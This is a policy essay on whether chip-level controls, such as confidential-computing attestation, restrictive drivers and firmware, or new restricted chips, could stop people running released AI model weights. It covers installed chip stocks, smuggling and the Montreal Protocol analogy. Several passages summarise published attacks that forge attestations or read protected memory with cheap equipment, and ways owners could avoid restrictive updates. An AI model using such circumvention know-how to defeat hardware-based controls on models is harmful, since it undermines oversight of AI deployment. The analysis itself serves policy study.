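Microsoft designed a $499 console to resist its owner, whereas Intel, AMD and NVIDIA designed the TEEs in their much more expensive server hardware mainly to resist malicious software, including software controlled by a cloud company. In October 2025, researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech showed that physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment were enough to forge the attestations that NVIDIA's confidential computing relies on (SecurityWeek, *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*).

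The chipmakers replied that they had never promised protection against physical attacks. AMD wrote in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigation because such attacks were out of scope. Intel took the same position in its *TEE.fail* announcement (2025). NVIDIA also excludes physical attacks, according to Creative Collaboration's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), which criticizes all three companies for not making the exclusion prominent. Schneier objected in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that these products are supposed to protect against exactly this kind of physical access.

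The exclusion is a serious problem for an encrypted release to the public, because people like Dana would keep the servers in their own buildings. If Dana forged an attestation report, the developer's key server would send the decryption key to a machine that didn't protect it.

Chipmakers can't fix the underlying weakness with an update, because it lies in how the processors encrypt memory. Sakurai (2026) argues in *TEE Anchor* that waiting for a robust hardware fix isn't realistic. An older Intel design for personal computers did resist this kind of attack, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow. The attacks are also getting cheaper. In September 2026 researchers disclosed DDRop, which breaks the memory protection in Intel and AMD server processors with a device that costs less than $200 to build, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP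 Confidential Computing* (2026).

AMD has made some exceptions to its position. In its August 2026 bulletin *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, it listed firmware updates against a different physical attack, although it considered that attack out of scope too. In November it announced a line of chips with built-in protection against tampering. These chips are for embedded uses such as defence systems and industrial equipment and are not data-centre GPUs. AMD expects to start production in the first half of 2028, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*.

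Breaking these protections doesn't always require physical access. In April 2026 Tom's Hardware described Fabricked, a software-only attack on AMD's server processors that lets a malicious cloud host read a protected virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation reports.

Until the hardware improves, the main defence against physical attacks is to check who has the machine. Under Sakurai's scheme, a cloud company or other organisation signs a certificate for the unique identifier of each of its processors. A verifier checks this certificate as well as the usual attestation report, which adds about five milliseconds. An attacker who extracts a signing key from a processor at home can forge reports, but they still carry that processor's identifier, which no trusted organisation has certified. Intel has proposed a similar scheme for its own processors. Both schemes depend on the organisation's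 physical security, so an employee with physical access to the servers might still attack them.

Some blockchain networks had already tried something close to a public encrypted release. They let anyone with a valid attestation report join, and gave that person's machine secrets. In 2025 researchers used a forged report to join the test version of one of them, Secret Network, and received a secret meant only for trusted machines. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an overview by an engineer at a company that builds such a network, found that every network that published a response either already had controls on who could join beyond the attestation report or added them afterwards.

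A developer who wanted to keep encrypted weights secret would have good reason to do the same and release the key only to data centres it trusted. Dana could then rent access to the model from one of them but couldn't run it on her own server.

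## The processors already in use

Even a lock that no owner could break would restrict only the chips that had it. Its effect would depend on how many older graphics cards, laptops and servers stayed in use, and on how much their makers could still change them.

### How many there are

By late 2025 the five largest designers of AI chips had shipped roughly 20 million of them, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI. NVIDIA had sold about half. Google came second with its TPUs, which it mostly uses in its own data centres, and Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei accounted for the rest.

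An accelerator from 2022 is much slower than one from 2025, so Epoch AI also measures the total in H100-equivalents. It divides each chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that all the chips sold by the end of 2025 also came to about 20 million H100-equivalents. Data centres take a few months to install what they buy, so perhaps 12 to 16 million of these were running.

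The total has grown a great deal since then. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that computing capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year. At that pace, the stock will reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. This figure is rough. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and it counts only dedicated AI accelerators from the five designers.

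Epoch AI found that the five largest cloud and internet companies owned 71% of this computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A government could reach all of that by dealing with five firms. The other 29% came to nearly 6 million H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI's count excludes most machines that can run a small model. In January 2024 NVIDIA said that more than 100 million PCs had its RTX graphics chips, and the market research firm Jon Peddie Research counted about 35 million desktop graphics cards shipped that year by all makers. Many gaming cards have only 8 gigabytes of memory, but that is enough for the 4.5-gigabyte version of Llama 3.1 8B.

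The graphics card in an ordinary gaming PC has its own memory. Apple's chips and AMD's Ryzen AI Max line let the CPU and GPU share one large pool of memory instead. PCs with the AMD chip can have up to 128 gigabytes, and in 2025 Apple introduced a Mac Studio with up to 512. These machines are slower than data-centre accelerators, but they can hold models that would otherwise need several graphics cards.

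A small model doesn't need a GPU. Microsoft has counted more than 1.4 billion active Windows devices, and many of them have enough memory for the 4.5-gigabyte Llama. The processor has to read all the weights from memory to generate each token, so the number of tokens it can generate per second is at most its memory speed divided by the size of the model. A laptop that reads 50 gigabytes a second could generate up to 11 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read.

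The largest models need much more memory. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model that an Epoch AI study of chip supply described as the most capable open model at the time, has about a trillion weights. At 4.5 bits each, they take up roughly 560 gigabytes. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory in total and would cost about $200,000 at Epoch AI's assumed price of $25,000 per chip. Two of the largest Mac Studios could also hold the model for about a tenth of that at their launch price, but they would run it more slowly.

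### Which machines an update could reach

Gomes thinks it might be possible to retrofit some governance features onto existing hardware. NVIDIA could certainly publish a driver that refused certain weight files, as it once published drivers that slowed cryptocurrency mining. But it would face all the difficulties of recognising a model, and it would also have to get the driver onto people's machines.

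The owner of a GeForce card can turn off automatic updates or reinstall an older driver. But new games often need new drivers, so many gamers would install the restriction without noticing it. A gamer who also wanted to run a blocked model could keep the old driver on a second disk. Some cards might never get the update, because NVIDIA stopped regular driver updates for its GTX 900 and 1000 series in October 2025 and plans to issue only security fixes for them until October 2028.

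New firmware can be harder to undo than a new driver because it can block a return to older versions. But the owner still has to install it the first time, and someone who has read that the next update will restrict their GPU has a strong reason not to.

Data-centre operators also tend to keep a driver they have tested, since an unexpected change could interrupt their customers' work. But they are easier to regulate than gamers. A rule requiring the five largest companies to install restrictive firmware could cover most of the world's AI computing within months, long before any new chip could. A rule about drivers would be less effective, because a customer who rents a whole GPU often installs the driver inside their own virtual machine, and the cloud company would have to check which version they had chosen.

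An update also can't add the H100's attestation hardware to NVIDIA's older A100 GPUs. NVIDIA sold about 900,000 A100s in 2022 and 2023, based on Epoch AI's quarterly figures. Many have 80 gigabytes of memory, enough to run a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

CPUs are the least promising target. Intel and AMD can update a CPU's microcode, but the update disappears whenever the CPU loses power. The computer's start-up firmware or operating system has to load it again each time, and an owner can choose versions that don't.

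| Hardware | Rough scale | Who issues updates | Can the owner decline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA and AMD data-centre GPUs | More than half of the 20 million AI chips shipped by late 2025 | The chipmaker | Yes, unless a law or contract requires them |
| Google's and Amazon's own chips | Most of the rest | Google and Amazon | They would be refusing their own updates |
| Huawei Ascend | About 6% of AI chips in 2025 | Huawei | Probably, unless China requires them |
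| Gaming GPUs | More than 100 million | The chipmaker | Yes |
| Macs and PCs with large shared memory | Apple and AMD don't publish a figure | Apple, or AMD and the PC's maker | Yes |
| Other CPUs | More than a billion | Intel, AMD, PC makers and operating systems | Yes |

Even NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, which only tracks and monitors GPUs, covers a number of GPUs equal to about 1% of the AI chips NVIDIA had sold by the end of 2025.

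### How quickly new chips outnumber old ones

If updates can't reach the old machines, a government could restrict the new ones and wait. Suppose that every accelerator sold from the start of 2027 had a restriction that worked. Let *U* be the computing power of all the accelerators that exist at that point, and suppose the total grows by a factor *g* each year. After *t* years the total is *Ug*<sup>*t*</sup>. The old chips supply at most *U* of it, so the unrestricted share is at most

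*U* / *Ug*<sup>*t*</sup> = *g*<sup>−*t*</sup>

The share is "at most" this because some old chips will have failed or gone to the scrapyard.

A reasonable value for *g* is 2.5. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. That is a growth rate for sales, not for the stock, but if sales keep growing at a steady rate, the accumulated total eventually grows at the same rate. The 2.6-fold growth in capacity over the past year is close to it. Starting from 50 million H100-equivalents gives these figures:

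| Years after the rule begins | Total, in millions of H100-equivalents | Unrestricted, in millions | Unrestricted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| 1 | 125 | 50 | 40% |
| 2 | 313 | 50 | 16% |
| 3 | 781 | 50 | 6.4% |
| 4 | 1,953 | 50 | 2.6% |

Unrestricted computing power stays at 50 million throughout, despite the apparent rapid success in the last column, because selling new chips doesn't change old ones. Released models don't become harder to run either. Kimi K2.6 will need no more memory in 2031 than it needs now, and it may need less if someone finds a better way to compress it, so an H100 server that can run it today will still be able to run it then.

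The stock of unrestricted processors shrinks only slowly as they wear out. NVIDIA had sold about 3.6 million H100s and similar H200s by the end of 2024, according to Epoch AI's quarterly figures. If 5% of the remaining chips failed each year, more than two million would still work after ten years.

The old accelerators' share of computing power also falls faster than their share of chips, which is the more informative figure for a person who needs only one chip. According to Epoch AI, the performance of a single chip has grown about 1.6 times a year. If total computing power grows 2.5 times a year, the number of chips grows only about 1.6 times (2.5 divided by 1.6). After four years, the old accelerators would supply 2.6% of the computing power but could still be about 17% of the chips.

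### The years before the first restricted chip

Such chips could not go on sale soon. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, which counts the operations a chip performs. Deploying it widely enough would take another four years. A chip that recognised particular models might take longer to develop, because metering does not require identifying which model is running.

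Companies would keep selling unrestricted chips while restricted ones were in development. Growing 2.5 times a year, the stock would reach about 4 times its current size in 18 months (2.5<sup>1.5</sup> ≈ 4.0) and 39 times in four years (2.5<sup>4</sup> ≈ 39). The unrestricted stock would therefore be between 200 million and 2 billion H100-equivalents when the first restricted chip went on sale. Four years later, it would make up 2.6% of the total but would still equal 4 to 39 times all the AI computing power in the world today.

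The upper figure is probably too high, because such growth is expensive. Epoch AI expected spending on AI chips and data centres to approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. If the stock grew more slowly, at 1.5 times a year, it would grow only 1.8 to 5 times during development, so fewer unrestricted chips would accumulate. But their share would also shrink more slowly, and four years after the first restricted chip they could still supply 20% of all computing power.

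Models improve much faster than this. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model for cybersecurity work, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind the best closed ones. If engineers began designing a restricted chip the day a closed model first showed a dangerous ability, an open-weight model with the same ability could well be released a year before the chip was ready, even on the shortest estimate.

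A licence scheme that relied on the security processors in existing NVIDIA GPUs could be ready sooner but would be weaker against physical attack.

### The comparison with the Montreal Protocol

Gomes accepts that chips without governance features will stay in use for years, but argues that governance can still work. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), and the phase-out of leaded petrol both allowed a transition of many years while setting stricter standards for new production. He argues that a policy "must govern the margin of new compute entering the ecosystem", and expects the ungoverned fraction to fall as governed chips spread.

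The 1987 Montreal Protocol phased out the production of CFCs but let people keep using the fridges they already had. Governments agreed the treaty after scientists found that CFCs from fridges, air conditioners and spray cans were damaging the ozone layer. Richer countries stopped making CFCs for nearly all uses by 1996, and developing countries by 2010.

But an old GPU, unlike old cooling equipment that used CFCs, needs only electricity to keep running, and its owner already has the weights. CFCs leak, so the owner of an old air conditioner had to refill it from time to time. As production fell, refills became scarce and expensive, and owners replaced their machines. In the mid-1990s smugglers brought thousands of tonnes of CFCs into the United States, largely for older cars. Leaded petrol was similar, since a car that needed it was useless without a fresh supply.

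CFCs also damage the ozone layer in proportion to the total amount people release, so a kilogram from any one fridge does little harm. Cutting new production by 95% therefore prevented most of the future harm, even though some people kept using the old chemicals. The same reasoning applies to AI only if its harm also depends on the total.

Training the largest models is such a case, and Gomes's reply is strong there. If the computing used in the biggest training runs keeps growing fourfold a year, roughly the recent trend, the biggest run in 2030 will need 256 times as much as the biggest in 2026. Someone with a warehouse of old H100s will fall further behind each year. The first of his three proposed rules, signed records of large training runs, could therefore become quite effective even while millions of ungoverned chips remain in use.

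Running very large numbers of AI agents also depends on total computing power. Kimi K2.6 uses about 32 billion of its weights for each token, which takes about 6.4 × 10<sup>10</sup> operations. A million copies, each producing 50 tokens a second, would need more than 10,000 H100s running at 30% of their peak speed. Including cooling and other equipment, they would draw about 15 megawatts. A computing facility of that size is hard to hide, and the authorities could look for it even if none of its chips contained a restriction.

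Writing messages in bulk takes far less computing. A billion 500-token messages written by Llama 3.1 8B would need about 8 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, which ten H100s running at 30% of their peak could perform in a month. A spammer would therefore be unaffected if the unrestricted share of the world's computing fell to 2.6%.

For other harms, a single adequate machine is enough. A person making synthetic child abuse images needs only one gaming graphics card. Someone who wants a model's help with a weapon may need only a few hundred answers, which a slow machine can produce. Even if 98% of new computers blocked such requests, this person would use a computer that didn't.

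Cyberattacks fall in between, because one machine may find one flaw in a company's software, but an attacker with more computing power can search more programs and try more approaches. Defenders can search the same programs, and they would probably have most of the new chips. The old GPUs' falling share of computing power does help here, because an attacker with a fixed number of them would face defenders whose computing power kept growing. If the world gets through the first few years, a model that is dangerous in 2027 may be much less so in 2031, once defenders have used better models to repair the flaws it can find.

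Violations of the Montreal Protocol are also easier to spot than violations of a rule about chips would be, because CFCs mix into the air and scientists can detect new production from far away. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and later measurements showed that much of the increase came from eastern China. A home computer running a forbidden model gives off heat like any other computer, so its emissions would not reveal the violation.

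### What happens to old chips

Epoch AI found that, for leading chips from NVIDIA's V100 (released in 2017) onward, the median time between a chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years. These chips stay useful for other work long afterwards, and their owners can also sell them. By 2025 a used V100 cost a few hundred dollars, though it had once been among the most expensive processors a company could buy. Unrestricted hardware that can run a small model therefore tends to get cheaper as data centres upgrade.

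A rule requiring new chips to block certain models could keep old chips in use for longer. Buyers who wanted those models would pay more for old chips, so owners would have less reason to scrap them. Demand can have the same effect without a rule, because higher rental prices make old chips worth running for longer. Hourly GPU rental prices rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI.

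A government could try to buy and destroy the old chips. The H100s and H200s sold by the end of 2024 cost about $90 billion at Epoch AI's estimated price of $25,000 each. Many owners would want more than they had paid, because a working chip earns money, and owners abroad could refuse to sell. Tracking the sale of used data-centre servers would be cheaper. They are heavy, use a lot of power and mostly belong to companies that keep records. Tens of millions of gaming cards that people sell to each other online would be much harder to track.

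### Smuggled and foreign chips

American export controls give some idea of how well a government can track accelerators. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about 3% of the world's stock but perhaps a third of China's. The largest alleged scheme involved $2.5 billion of NVIDIA chips in servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro.

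Much of the trade is in small quantities. Reporters found more than 70 sellers in China in 2024, many of whom had a few dozen chips to sell each month, and one case in Epoch AI's list involves a student with six chips. Epoch AI's central assumption is that only about a quarter of all diversion has been discovered. A policy can still slow China's training of frontier models despite a leak of 3%, but it can't stop one determined group from running Kimi K2.6, because that group needs only a single server with eight chips.

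A rule for new chips would make smuggling easier than it is now. Smugglers could deal in old GPUs, which would be legal to own in most countries and would have no tracking feature.

Makers outside the rule's jurisdiction are the other source of unrestricted chips. Huawei's Ascend line accounted for about 6% of AI chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Huawei has these chips made without TSMC, which makes nearly every other company's AI chips. The Ascend 910C, which Huawei was already shipping in 2024, has about three quarters of an H100's computing power. Both llama.cpp and vLLM can run models on Ascend chips, so their owners don't need special software.

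For now, Chinese AI chips are mostly sold within China. Epoch AI (2026) assigns all of them to Chinese customers because it found no evidence of significant sales elsewhere. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that China has about 10% of the AI computing capacity companies have installed since 2022, including chips that China makes itself, compared with 72% for the United States. A rule that bound American chip designers would therefore cover nearly all new data-centre accelerators outside China, at least at first.

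Whether it stayed that way would depend partly on the rule. A buyer in Indonesia or Brazil who could choose between an NVIDIA chip that blocks some models and a Huawei chip that runs everything might well pick the Huawei chip, even though it is slower. The Montreal Protocol dealt with a similar problem by banning its members from trading CFCs with countries that stayed out, and eventually every country joined. A similar agreement on chips would have to include China, whose companies make the Ascend and also publish many of the best open-weight models. China might agree to restrict models that could help terrorists, but it would be less likely to accept an American list of forbidden Chinese models.

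### Consumer hardware

Current American proposals barely cover computers that individuals own. They build on export controls, so they don't apply to a computer that someone buys and uses in the United States. The controls also exclude most gaming cards. A chip not designed or marketed for data centres is exempt unless its "total processing performance" reaches 4,800. This score is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. NVIDIA's RTX 5080 performs about 225 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 3,600 and is exempt, but the faster RTX 5090 is not.

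The exemption makes sense for controls meant to slow the training of large models. Training one on gaming cards would take thousands of them, and a stricter rule would burden millions of customers who only want to play games. But the exemption is a problem for restricting released weights, because it leaves out the machines a lone user is most likely to own.

The score also excludes memory, which usually determines whether a model will run at all. The 512-gigabyte Mac Studio scores far below 4,800 but has more memory than six H100s.
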